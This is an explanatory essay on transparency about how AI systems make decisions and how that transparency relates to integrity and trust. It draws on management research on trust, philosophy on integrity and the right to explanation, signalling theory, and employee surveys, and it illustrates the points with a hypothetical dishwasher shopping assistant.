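# Transparency about how an AI system decides, and its place in the system's integrity

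## What trust, integrity and transparency mean

In AI research, transparency about the decision process means giving a person a true and understandable account of how a system reached a decision. Researchers who study how people work with AI systems often treat this transparency as part of a system's integrity, and integrity as one of the grounds for trusting the system. The field borrowed the terms "trust" and "integrity" from research on managers and employees and from moral philosophy, and both already had several meanings.

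Suppose someone asks the shopping assistant on a retailer's website which dishwasher to buy. The assistant is a program built on a language model, the kind of AI that writes text. It recommends one machine and adds a note that it compared twelve machines on price, water use and repair records, and gave repair records the most weight. The buyer can check little of this, and she loses money if the advice is bad. She trusts the assistant if she believes it will serve her well. Reliance means following or using a system's output, so she relies on the assistant if she orders the machine, which she could do without much trust. The assistant's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust, whatever she believes about it. The note is a disclosure, meaning a release of information, and it provides transparency only if it is true and she understands it. The assistant's integrity concerns whether it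 really gives repair records the most weight, even when another machine would earn the retailer a bigger commission.

### The grounds of trust

Much of the work on trust in AI starts from a model that three management scholars built for people in organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is the central part of this definition, and it distinguishes trusting someone from being able to predict them. Staff can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news if he always does so, but this makes them less willing to bring him any.

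Mayer and colleagues reduced earlier lists of what makes a person seem trustworthy to three factors: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain, so a good engineer may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted person seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the truster's perception that the trusted person adheres to principles the truster finds acceptable.

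Each of these can vary without the others, and the same paper gives the example of a would-be mentor. A junior employee may know that a senior colleague is brilliant and scrupulous but still keep quiet about her mistakes, because he has no attachment to her and might use what he learns to help the company at her expense. A kind mentor who lacks ability could seriously harm her career by not knowing what to tell whom. The model also allows for some people trusting more readily than others, whoever they are dealing with.

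Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the parties have dealt with each other enough for benevolence to show. This helps explain why integrity appeals to AI researchers. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* that people's encounters with AI agents are often short and that nobody knows how far emotional bonds form in them. Integrity, they argued, can matter even in a brief exchange.

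A workplace study supports the model. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months, during which their employer introduced a more acceptable appraisal system. Trust in top management rose, apparently because employees came to see it as having more ability, benevolence and integrity. Because the study was about trust in managers, applying the model to a machine takes some adjustment.

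In *Trust in automation*, the engineers Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar systems. They sorted the information on which a person can base trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it operates, in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

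| Ground of trust in a person | Counterpart in automation | What the dishwasher buyer wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Have its past recommendations turned out to be good machines? |
| Integrity | Process | How does it rank the machines, and does it rank them that way every time? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Did the retailer build it to help buyers choose, or to clear stock? |

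Process is the counterpart of integrity because both concern what governs conduct rather than how one action turned out. Someone who has watched a colleague keep promises that were hard to keep infers a principle behind them and expects it to hold in new situations. Similarly, a buyer who understands that an assistant ranks dishwashers by repair records can form an expectation about how it will rank next year's models. Lee and See wrote that trust at this level is in the agent and not in its specific actions, and they put consistency and openness under process along with integrity.

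The match is looser than it looks in the table. Whether an algorithm suits the situation and serves the user's goals is mainly a test of fitness, while integrity also requires that the principle be acceptable. An assistant that found the ideal dishwasher by searching the buyer's private messages would pass the test of fitness but, for most buyers, fail on integrity. Researchers also differ on where openness belongs. Lee and See assigned it to process wherever it appeared in the earlier models they tabulated. Mayer and colleagues thought that openness with people in general would bear on integrity, but that openness with the trusting person would bear on benevolence. On their view, an assistant that shows a buyer how it chose for her may seem both principled and well disposed towards her.

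### Integrity

Writers on management use the word "integrity" loosely. Palanski and Yammarino (2007), in *Integrity and Leadership*, complained that the subject had too many definitions, too little theory and too few rigorous studies. They found five recurring senses in the literature they reviewed: wholeness, consistency of words and actions, consistency in adversity, being true to oneself, and moral behaviour. They proposed keeping the word for consistency between what someone says and does.

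Philosophers have debated similar meanings of integrity. Wholeness is the sense that also applies to objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* gives the examples of a database that errors have not corrupted and a defence system that nobody has breached. In a person, wholeness means having desires and commitments that fit together. Being true to oneself is narrower, and on the view associated with the philosopher Bernard Williams it means keeping to the few commitments that give one's life its point. Adversity matters because keeping to a principle is easy when there is no pressure to abandon it. Miller's *Integrity*, a survey of the philosophical debate, describes a person who values a political cause but acts against it at the first mild opposition.

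A person can be whole, steadfast and true to himself and still be immoral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a used-car seller who is wholeheartedly dedicated to getting as much money as possible and lies blatantly to close a deal. He has no inner conflict, but hardly anyone would say he has integrity. This is why there is a fifth sense of integrity, moral behaviour, and a long dispute about how much morality integrity requires.

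In her influential article *Integrity* (1987), Lynne McFall argued, as Miller reports it, that we can grant a person integrity without approving of her principles, but we must be able to see them as principles that a reasonable person might consider very important. The single-minded pursuit of other people's approval does not qualify. McFall also held that integrity involves an attitude "that there are some things that one is not prepared to do" (quoted by Mehrotra and colleagues). Someone who would do anything for enough money has preferences rather than principles, even if he acts on them consistently.

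Mayer and colleagues adapted McFall's account of integrity by requiring that the principles be acceptable to the trusting person, rather than to a reasonable one. Miller notes that few philosophers support tying integrity to an observer's own standards, since a committed Nazi would then have integrity in the eyes of other Nazis. This is tolerable in a theory of why people trust one another, because people who share a bad principle may well trust each other on the strength of it. But high perceived integrity does not prove that the principles are good. Integrity here means adherence to principles that the person relying on you finds acceptable, shown in words that match conduct.

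Only some of this carries over to a machine that has no inner commitments. Wholeness carries over in the way it applies to databases. Consistency between words and actions carries over best. Anyone with access to the workings can compare the assistant's note about repair records with the ranking it performed, without deciding whether a program can mean what it prints. A program that writes paragraphs about its own recommendations provides many more words to check than the autopilots in Lee and See's review did.

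Engineers can test consistency in adversity as behaviour, by checking whether the ranking stays the same when a user insists on changing it or a commission favours a different one. The program feels no temptation, so it deserves no credit for courage. Being true to oneself does not apply, because a machine of this kind has no projects that give its existence a point. Moral behaviour applies only in part, since the machine's conduct can conform to acceptable principles but praise and blame go to people. Lee and See made a related point when they wrote that automation lacks intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers.

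McFall's condition likewise applies only in part. Being unprepared to do something is an attitude, which the machine lacks, but designers can build in a limit on its conduct. If the retailer's engineers have made it impossible for commission to enter the ranking, the buyer has good reason to care about that limit, whether or not it reflects any attitude.

### Transparency, honesty, explainability and interpretability

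Researchers often don't distinguish between these terms. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) reviewed 329 papers and grouped explainability, transparency and interpretability under one heading, which covered 53 papers, more than any other. They nonetheless hold that the three terms are not interchangeable. Mehrotra and colleagues count honesty, transparency and fairness as principles related to integrity. They distinguish honesty, which concerns a system's capabilities and confidence, from transparency, which concerns how it decides.

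The four are easiest to tell apart when one is present and the other three are missing. Honesty means not asserting what one believes to be false. A neighbour who recommends a dishwasher and admits that he couldn't say why is honest, but he hasn't explained his choice, he can't explain it, and nobody can follow how he made it. Whether a program believes anything is open to dispute, so when a shopping assistant misleads a buyer, we can attribute dishonesty with some confidence only to the people who wrote or approved the text.

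Explainability is a system's capacity to produce an explanation of its output, but that explanation can be false. For example, the retailer's program might rank machines with a neural network, a set of learned numbers too large for anyone to follow, that favours whichever machines pay the most commission. A button beside the recommendation could then bring up a fluent paragraph about repair records that the retailer's staff know is false, leaving the buyer worse off than with no explanation.

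A system is interpretable if a person can follow its mechanism. A rule that adds up points for price, water use and repairs on one sheet of paper is highly interpretable. It remains so even if the retailer locks the sheet in a drawer, gives the program no way of explaining its output, and tells customers that an expert picks every machine by hand. But customers then have no chance to follow the rule.

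An example of transparency on its own is harder to construct. Suppose the program again uses a network nobody can follow and cannot explain its output. The retailer states in a plain-language notice beside each recommendation that a network trained on past sales picks five machines, and that staff then move the one with the highest commission to the top. The notice is true, and the buyer understands from it why she was shown that machine first. The retailer is transparent about the decision, even though it lies about delivery times further down the same page.

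These cases are contrived. In practice, one property often helps another. For example, a rule that staff can follow is much easier to describe accurately. However, Lee and See pointed out that the best-performing automation sometimes needs algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, and that a simpler, less capable system may then be the better choice because people can judge when to trust it.

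### Appropriate trust, and why reliance is a separate measure

Giving up capability to help people judge how much to trust a system makes sense only if the goal is trust that fits the system. Lee and See began their review with cases of too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed the Airbus A320 they were flying. After the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. More trust might have helped in the mills, but it would not have helped on the ship.

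Appropriate trust matches a system's actual trustworthiness, while over-trust exceeds it and under-trust falls short of it. Lee and See's advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also wanted trust to change as the system's capability changes and to be specific to each function, so that a buyer might rightly trust the assistant on dishwashers but distrust it on plumbing.

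Greater trust is also a poor target because it is easy to produce. Lee and See cite an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. The retailer could supply all of these without improving its recommendations. The note about twelve machines might also raise trust whether or not it is true. A rise in trust after a disclosure is therefore good only if people had trusted the system less than it deserved. To know that, a researcher needs an independent measure of how much trust it deserves, such as the one in the formal test that Mehrotra and colleagues wrote for an experiment on estimating calories.

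Reliance needs to be measured separately from trust because either can occur without the other. On Lee and See's account, trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and an intention comes between them, with other factors affecting each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Another may trust it but have more confidence in his own ability, and so keep control. People may also rely on someone or something they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Similarly, the buyer might order the recommended dishwasher simply because her kitchen is flooding and it is the only one in stock.

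Mehrotra and colleagues likewise treat trust as a subjective belief and reliance as something an observer can record. They call it inconsistency when people rely on the party they trust less. Lee and See cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaires or only at people's choices would have missed this discrepancy.

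## Why openness about a decision is taken as a sign of integrity

Mehrotra and colleagues count honesty about how an AI system makes decisions as a form of integrity, so they regard explanation as a way to strengthen the system's integrity. Many people who work with AI also want this openness, though for more practical reasons.

### What employees want from colleagues and from AI

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 22 Microsoft employees for about an hour each about great colleagues and great AI tools they had worked with. From the interviews, they listed 75 qualities and sorted them under ability, benevolence, integrity and cooperativeness. The first three headings come from Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, and the researchers added cooperativeness from studies of teamwork.

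Some interviewees explicitly connected integrity with openness. One said that "someone with integrity is never going to shy away from transparency". Another described integrity as congruence, "when what you're saying matches what you're doing". They may have been answering a direct question, since the interviewers ended by asking, when time allowed, what each heading meant for a person and for an AI.

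The researchers then surveyed 1,534 employees. 732 rated how important the qualities were in a human co-worker, and the other 802 rated the same qualities, in the same words, for an AI. To keep the survey short, each person rated only 31 to 44 of the 75 qualities, so each quality received roughly 350 to 450 ratings for people and as many for AI. The scale ran from "detrimental" to "essential", so people could also report that they disliked a quality, such as warmth in an AI.

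Fifteen of the qualities came under integrity. Eleven of those were grouped as "transparency and principle", which included honesty, openness about reasoning, admitting uncertainty and keeping track of sources. Respondents wanted seven of the eleven more strongly from AI than from people. The other four integrity qualities concerned dependability. Ratings for AI and human co-workers clearly differed on only one of these, owning accountability, which respondents wanted more from humans. Integrity had the widest average gap between human and AI ratings of any heading, and it was the only heading under which no quality met substantial opposition.

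The written comments help explain the gap. Of the explanations respondents gave for rating an AI's integrity qualities highly, 71.7% concerned assessing its output and catching errors. One respondent called it essential for an AI to signal uncertainty, because they needed to know how reliable the information was to adjust course. An employee can ask an AI for its sources to catch its mistakes without trusting it or believing it has principles. The survey therefore shows that employees expect a good AI to be open, but the researchers were the ones who classified openness as part of integrity.

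The ratings don't clearly support classing openness as part of integrity. When Choudhuri and colleagues regrouped the qualities by how strongly respondents wanted them, honesty was grouped with reliability and fair-mindedness, while showing sources, uncertainty and limits was grouped with planning the work and keeping it on course. People can want two qualities equally and still understand them quite differently, so the regrouping doesn't show what openness means to them. But it provides no evidence that they see honesty and openness as the same thing.

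Another part of the survey suggests that openness alone counts for less than checking the work. The researchers asked what is good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work and then passes it on. In 63.6% of the 991 usable answers, respondents said that the sender should read and verify the work first. Only 11.9% said that the sender should disclose the use of AI, and 5% rejected any special duty to disclose it or thought that the real lapse was failing to use AI. Fourteen respondents objected to warnings that a text is AI-generated and needs checking, which many people would consider a model of candour. One complained that such senders were "subcontracting the work to ME". The warning may be true, but it annoyed these respondents because it showed that the sender had not done the checking they thought they were owed.

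These findings all come from one large technology company, where most respondents used AI several times a day. The researchers invited 20,000 employees and received 2,146 responses (10.7%), probably with people who held strong views overrepresented. They discarded 612 responses that failed quality checks. They recorded what respondents said they wanted, which may differ from how respondents treat a colleague or a program that lacks it.

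### Where questionnaires and frameworks put openness

Researchers who measure trust in AI with questionnaires have to decide whether to score integrity separately. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) reports a study that began with separate items for benevolence, integrity and competence. The researchers then used factor analysis to find which answers tended to rise and fall together. The benevolence and integrity items formed one cluster, which the researchers named "human-like trust", and the competence items formed another, which they named "functionality trust".

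A respondent who thought well of the AI's intentions tended to think well of its principles too. This may be a halo effect, or people may have too little information to tell the two apart in a machine. Either way, if a disclosure raised the "human-like" score, a researcher could not tell whether users now saw the AI as more principled or as better intentioned towards them. Lee and See had already disagreed with Mayer and colleagues about which of these openness supports.

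Computer scientists have approached the matter from the engineering side. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, started from ability, benevolence and integrity, added predictability, and asked which techniques could support them. They sorted the techniques into four families:

- Fairness techniques detect or prevent discrimination against particular groups.
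- Explainability techniques explain and interpret an output for the people concerned, including users.
- Auditability techniques let regulators and other third parties supervise, challenge or monitor a system.
- Safety techniques keep a system working as intended when someone attacks it.

This list includes both openness to the user and openness to an inspector. A retailer could provide either without the other, for instance by letting an auditor examine its dishwasher rankings while telling buyers nothing about them.

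Toreini and colleagues also noted that good conduct increases trust only when people can see it. If engineers clean a data set so that a system treats people more fairly, users will trust it more only if they notice better results or read about them. When nobody can follow how a system works, people can still see its accuracy and speed, which are evidence of ability, but they can judge its integrity only by judging whoever built or uses it. Toreini and colleagues called this indirect trust hard to justify after personal data scandals such as the one involving Facebook and Cambridge Analytica.

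### An open process as evidence of principle

The simplest argument for linking openness to integrity is that openness helps people judge the principles behind a decision, which they can't observe directly. Outcomes are poor evidence of those principles, because different principles often lead to the same outcome. For example, an AI shopping assistant might recommend a dishwasher because of its repair record or because of the commission on the sale. The process that led to the recommendation is better evidence, because it includes which factors counted and how much.

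People who make this argument often add that someone with good principles has little reason to hide how they decide. On this view, willingness to disclose is itself evidence of integrity, whatever the disclosure contains. The interviewee who said that people of integrity never shy away from transparency was reasoning this way.

Both versions have the same weakness: openness can be easy to imitate. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) builds its account of trust around this problem. It distinguishes a model's actual trustworthiness from the cues people use to judge it. A cue is anything in a system that contributes to a user's trust, including explanations, accuracy figures, documentation and an attractive page. On this account, transparency gives people material for judging a system but does not by itself show that the system deserves trust.

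A little probability theory shows how much an imitable cue is worth. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an assistant is honest after a buyer sees a note are

odds before the note × P(note, if honest) / P(note, if dishonest).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all shopping assistants rank products in the way their retailers claim, and that 90% of these honest assistants print a note about their method. Suppose 80% of the dishonest ones print one too, because notes are easy to add. A buyer who sees a note should then raise her estimate that the assistant is honest from 50% to about 53%. If she sees no note, she should lower it to about 33%. The saying about people of integrity covers only the first probability, that the honest usually disclose, which is a reason to be wary of silence. To learn much from a disclosure, she also needs to know that the dishonest usually don't disclose.

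Liao and Sundar drew a remedy from signalling theory, which biologists use to explain why animals' signals are often reliable even when deception would be rewarded. A signal stays reliable if those who lack the quality it advertises don't have the resources to produce it. Liao and Sundar therefore urged the industry to favour "expensive" cues, such as certification by an established review board, audit trails and thorough documentation. Suppose that, in the invented market, 60% of honest retailers pass an independent audit of their rankings but only 5% of dishonest ones do. An assistant that has passed the audit then has about a 92% probability of being honest.

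A cue distinguishes honest retailers from dishonest ones if it is harder for the dishonest ones to provide, and a high cost alone does not ensure this. Liao and Sundar rate a user-friendly visual explanation as more expensive than an accuracy figure. But a polished visual explanation costs an honest and a dishonest retailer about the same, so it mostly separates rich firms from poor ones. Liao and Sundar worried that expensive cues would push out smaller businesses. An audit is different because a dishonest retailer has to fool the auditor as well as pay the fee.

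Even a truthful cue can mislead. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted only if its makers use it truthfully, it reflects something about the model's real trustworthiness, and it leads the intended users to judge that trustworthiness well. Explanations often fail on the last point. Some users assume that a system that can explain itself must be capable, without weighing the explanation's content. Researchers call this the explainability heuristic. To test a cue, they can make the model better or worse and see whether users' trust changes accordingly. If the assistant's note raises trust by the same amount when the ranking is based on commission, the note is not evidence of principle, even if the retailer wrote it sincerely.

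The argument from evidence therefore supports openness that someone can check, but gives little support to a mere show of openness. A retailer could publish its sales data, its staff handbook and the code of its ranking program and still make a false claim on the only page buyers read.

### Reasons for people who cannot walk away

Some philosophers think that decision-makers owe people an explanation whether or not it is good evidence of anything. Kate Vredenburgh gives the most developed version of this view in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). The paper opens with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* who goes through a whole criminal process without learning the charge. Its real-world example is IMPACT, a system that the city of Washington introduced in 2009 to score its teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody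 to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. To establish one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that its cost is tolerable. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This means being able to put their interests to decision-makers, to plan their conduct around the rules, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected.
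2. The interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, because such institutions are legitimate and fair only if the people subject to them can do these things.
3. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten the interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other information would.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
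6. People subject to such institutions therefore have a right to explanations.

Without knowing how the model scored them, the dismissed teachers could not point out errors in their scores, change their teaching to meet the standard, or argue that the standard was a bad one.

Vredenburgh is concerned with legitimacy and fairness, but her conclusion can be extended to integrity. If giving reasons is one of the principles that people can reasonably demand of an employer or a welfare office, refusing to give them is in itself a failure of integrity, even if the refusal hides nothing. Openness is then part of integrity as well as evidence for it. This also makes a false explanation more serious, because it wrongs the person who receives it as well as being worthless as evidence. Vredenburgh says that a false explanation is useless or harmful to someone trying to defend their interests.

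According to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a short notice of the philosopher Seth Lazar's work, he argues that governing power must be open to wide public knowledge and to challenge, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

These arguments apply to fewer cases than the everyday link between openness and integrity does. A dishwasher buyer who dislikes a retailer's secrecy can shop elsewhere, so she has no claim on the retailer under Vredenburgh's argument. The argument is strongest where an institution can seriously affect people's prospects and they cannot easily leave.

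Vredenburgh considers whether evidence of wrongdoing would serve people as well as an explanation. Kyle Behm, a young man with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. No employer gave him an explanation, but his father used the tip to file a discrimination complaint with the federal agency responsible. Behm seems to have needed only evidence, which is easier to provide than an explanation.

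Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most applicants would not have seen what the score meant. Similarly, someone who learns that she missed out on a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer used it as a stand-in for trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one. She needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant before she can dispute it. This reply is convincing up to a point. But Vredenburgh also wants free experts to help provide explanations, and a critic could ask whether an expert with full access to the system might protect the applicant just as well without explaining anything to her. That may be true for correcting errors, but an applicant who wants to plan her own conduct still needs to know the rules herself.

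Vredenburgh also raises a dilemma about explanations. A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, while a full one may be too complicated to use. Tailoring an explanation to each person would solve this but could be far too expensive for institutions. She answers that a general description of the rules, with reasons for them, is usually enough. Her example is an Australian government program that sent mistaken debt notices to welfare recipients with seasonal or insecure work because it treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly across the year. Anyone who knows about this method can see what went wrong without knowing officials' motives or the full details of a particular case.

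The example suits her answer because the faulty rule was simple. When a large neural network makes the decision, people may be unable to state such a rule. Vredenburgh would then let the institution explain the decision through a simpler set of rules that roughly matches the network's behaviour, but those rules may leave out the factor that decided someone's case.

*No right to an explanation* disputes her conclusion, arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. The explanations it considers include those of particular bureaucratic decisions. If this is correct, an institution that stays silent has often broken no duty, and its silence alone does not show that it lacks integrity. Openness could still show integrity, as keeping an unenforceable promise does, because people of principle commonly do more than others can demand of them.

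### Fair procedures and unwelcome outcomes

Openness may also matter to people who have been turned down. An institution that hands out jobs, loans or school places has to reject some applicants, and a rejection looks the same to them whether the process was fair or rigged. People accept an unwelcome outcome more readily if they believe the process was fair, but they have good grounds to believe this only if they can see some of the process. An open process therefore gives rejected applicants a reason to accept the result and to regard the decision-maker as principled.

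The step about acceptance is a psychological claim. Mayer and Davis found that trust rose after an employer changed its appraisal system, which fits the claim. But the employer changed both the system itself and what employees could see of it, so we can't tell from the study whether making the old system more visible would have raised trust.

A process sometimes has to be visible to be fair. Vredenburgh points out that people compete fairly for a scarce benefit only if they are about equally able to meet the rules. If some applicants know the selection criteria and others have to guess, the competition is unfair even when the assessor applies the criteria perfectly. Knowing the criteria also lets rejected applicants check whether the assessor applied them to everyone. One Microsoft respondent's team has to reject some proposed sales deals, often despite emotional protests from customers and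 sales staff. "If we can't hold up under pressure, it drives inconsistent outcomes", the respondent wrote. A customer who knows the team's rules can take a refusal as evidence that the team follows them. Without that knowledge, the customer may suspect that others won approval by protesting harder.

Acceptance is a flawed goal because an institution can manufacture it. A company might calm rejected applicants by publishing a diagram of its hiring process and inviting comments that nobody reads. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (*Beyond Abstract Compliance*, 2026) warn that organisations can claim ethical legitimacy by adopting lists of principles without changing what they do or who holds power. They add that people who have lived with surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust an AI system even if it complies with all of those principles.

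A defender of the argument can reply that seeing a process matters because it allows people to reject an unfair one. Once the rule behind the Australian debt notices became known, its victims had more reason to fight them. Openness about an unfair process should therefore reduce acceptance. If seeing the company's diagram makes applicants more content with a rigged process as well as a fair one, it is soothing them without informing them. The argument from fairness thus supports openness mainly when people have a real chance to object.

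### Whether a good record is enough

People may not need to understand how a process works before relying on it. Passengers sensibly board aircraft without understanding autopilots, because aircraft have an excellent safety record. If an AI system has performed well over thousands of cases, perhaps that record justifies relying on it, and an explanation adds only comfort.

People often reason this way about their colleagues. An interviewee in Choudhuri et al. described working with someone, realising how good they were, and trusting them from then on. A survey respondent did not care whether a colleague's work was observable "so long as it gets done at the end of the day".

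This objection has considerable force against the argument from evidence. A long record in conditions like the present ones can be better evidence than an explanation that nobody can check. But it is mainly evidence of ability. Toreini and colleagues point out that accuracy and speed do not establish the other qualities on which trust depends. A shopping assistant might have an excellent record of recommending dishwashers that customers keep, and still steer each customer to the most profitable of several good ones. Customers would never find this out from their own experience, because they would not buy all the dishwashers and compare them.

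A record is also less informative when performance varies in unexpected ways. Another of the Microsoft interviewees said that a human colleague's work would never rate below one, whereas an AI's might be "a 100, a 0.1, or a minus one". Past successes are a weak guide to the next case if the worst failures are rare and severe. Knowing something about how the AI decides can then help a user recognise a case unlike the earlier ones.

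The objection is much weaker against Vredenburgh's argument. Even if the model used in Washington had identified bad teachers with near-perfect accuracy, a teacher would still not have known what to change to keep her job, and the few teachers it misjudged would have had no way to show the mistake. A good record gives the city a reason to rely on the model, but it doesn't help a teacher defend herself.

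### The charge of a double standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A manager who turns down an applicant can explain the decision fluently, but people often know little about what really influenced them. If society accepts this from managers, judges and doctors, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Yet employees in the Microsoft survey wanted most of the qualities under "transparency and principle" more strongly from AI than from a colleague.

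Vredenburgh avoids the charge by applying her demand for explanations to people as well as algorithms. Her argument covers any institution that depends on informed self-advocacy for its fairness, including one run by humans, like the court that torments Josef K. She thinks that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because she expects software to make explanations easier to provide. On her view, secretive human institutions ought to explain themselves too, so pointing to them doesn't weaken her argument.

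The employees' attitude has a different defence. Choudhuri and colleagues found that respondents could often learn about a colleague's reasoning and doubts by watching how the colleague approached a problem, took criticism and corrected mistakes. They wanted an AI to set out its reasoning and doubts explicitly because they had fewer other ways to learn about them. Asking an AI for more explanation can therefore be consistent with holding it and colleagues to the same standard, just as an employer might ask a stranger for references but not someone who has worked there for ten years.

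This defence supports asking an AI for its sources, its uncertainty and the main considerations behind its answer, but not insisting on a complete account of its inner workings. People expect to get the former from a colleague over time, but nobody has ever had the latter. The defence also weakens as users gain experience with a particular system, unless the supplier keeps changing that system.

### Whose integrity is at issue

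A buyer who reads the note about twelve dishwashers might conclude that the program has principles, or that the retailer does. Researchers disagree about which conclusion she should draw.

One view is that people can rely on an AI but cannot properly trust it. Trusting someone, in the full moral sense, means expecting something of their motives and character and holding them responsible if they let you down. A program can disappoint its users but cannot betray them, because it has no obligations to break. If integrity is a ground for this kind of trust, only people can have it.

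Amugongo and colleagues take a similar view. They object to treating trustworthiness as a property that engineers can build into a product and certify, because this moves trust from people to artefacts and can hide who is responsible. They argue that anyone who uses an AI system enters an indirect relationship with its developers, the organisation that deploys it and its regulators, and that trust in AI is possible only if these people act with integrity. These people should disclose training data, document their checks and keep records that others can audit, even where no law requires it.

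Their account draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They conclude that trust grows out of long collaboration, in which people repair the relationship when something goes wrong, and that a single explanation at the moment of decision cannot replace that collaboration. In one of their examples, patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers work together on an AI system that would advise a hospital on prescribing antibiotics. They set its goals, decide which data to use, and help design the explanations. Openness here is a way of treating people as partners, and it begins long before the system makes any decision. The example illustrates their principles but does not test them, and people are unlikely to get this involved for an ordinary purchase such as a dishwasher.

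Liao and Sundar take the other side for practical reasons, setting aside trust in the company to focus on the model. A model has what they call process integrity to the degree that its way of deciding suits the user's goal. It should, for instance, pursue the right objective, avoid flawed logic and follow accepted practice in its field. A model can do all of this without a conscience. But like Lee and See's idea of process, process integrity is mainly a measure of how fit the model is for its task. Liao and Sundar place respect for privacy, which many people would consider a matter of principle, under the benevolence of the makers' intentions.

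Users sometimes seem to judge an AI system by the people who made it. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) reports interviews about a computer-vision app for birdwatchers. Participants thought the app was well-intentioned because of the good reputation of the birdwatching community, to which both they and the developers belonged. Some contrasted it with advertising or with voice assistants that might be monitoring them. These remarks concern benevolence, but they fit the pattern Toreini and colleagues described, in which people's opinion of the makers shapes their opinion of the system.

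Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed Microsoft employees about AI, wording the questions to take no position on machine minds. They asked about conduct that people can observe, such as whether an AI "acts with your interests at heart". When respondents explained why they rated an AI low on qualities such as taking ownership or sharing credit, 59% of the explanations said that accountability had to stay with humans. Respondents also expected accountability from colleagues who used AI. One expected a co-worker to be able to explain a piece of work and would not accept the excuse that an AI had generated it.

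One kind of integrity can be present without the other, which is a reason to keep both. Suppose a retailer sincerely wants its assistant to favour reliable machines and trains it on past sales. Because its staff used to push the machines with the highest commission, the program learns to favour those, while the note beside each recommendation still cites repair records. Nobody has lied, but the program's stated reasons don't match how it chooses, and a buyer who trusts the note will be misled. It would be unfair to call the retailer dishonest at this point, but integrity is still in question, even though a program has no character, because this mismatch harms the buyer.

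If an engineer then discovers that the note doesn't match the ranking, and the managers decide to keep the note because it sells dishwashers, the retailer has lost its integrity even though the program hasn't changed. The retailer has a duty to check the note against the ranking and correct the note if the two differ.

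## What counts as transparency for the person affected

Most organisations that publish AI principles ask for transparency, but they differ on what should be disclosed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines from companies, government agencies, research institutions, professional bodies and others. Transparency appeared in 73, more than any other principle.

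The researchers reached that count by grouping eight terms, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. The organisations behind the guidelines differed widely on what to communicate. Some wanted developers to publish source code or to say that they were using AI. Others wanted information about the evidence for using it, its limitations, its possible impact, the relevant laws, who was responsible for it, or how much money was invested in it. A bank could publish its source code, its AI budget and a list of the laws it follows without telling a rejected applicant anything about her own case.

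The organisations also had different reasons for wanting transparency. They most often presented it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some wanted it for legal reasons or to foster trust, and a few connected it with democracy. Source code may help an engineer who is looking for faults, and a budget may help a voter, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank turned her down needs different information.

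Jobin and colleagues placed "acting with integrity" under responsibility, next to accountability and liability, and kept transparency separate. They did this sorting themselves, so it doesn't show that the people who wrote the guidelines saw no connection between integrity and transparency. Many researchers on trust assume that openness is part of integrity, but the review doesn't present it that way.

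### Disclosure, clarity and accuracy

Research on organisations divides the subject more usefully. *Organizational transparency* (Schnackenberg and Tomlinson, 2016) splits transparency into disclosure, clarity and accuracy. To be transparent, an organisation has to release the relevant information, make it understandable to the people it is for, and get it right. *Organizational responses to transparency determinants*, which adopts the same division, criticises most studies for treating transparency as a single quantity and often measuring it by disclosure alone.

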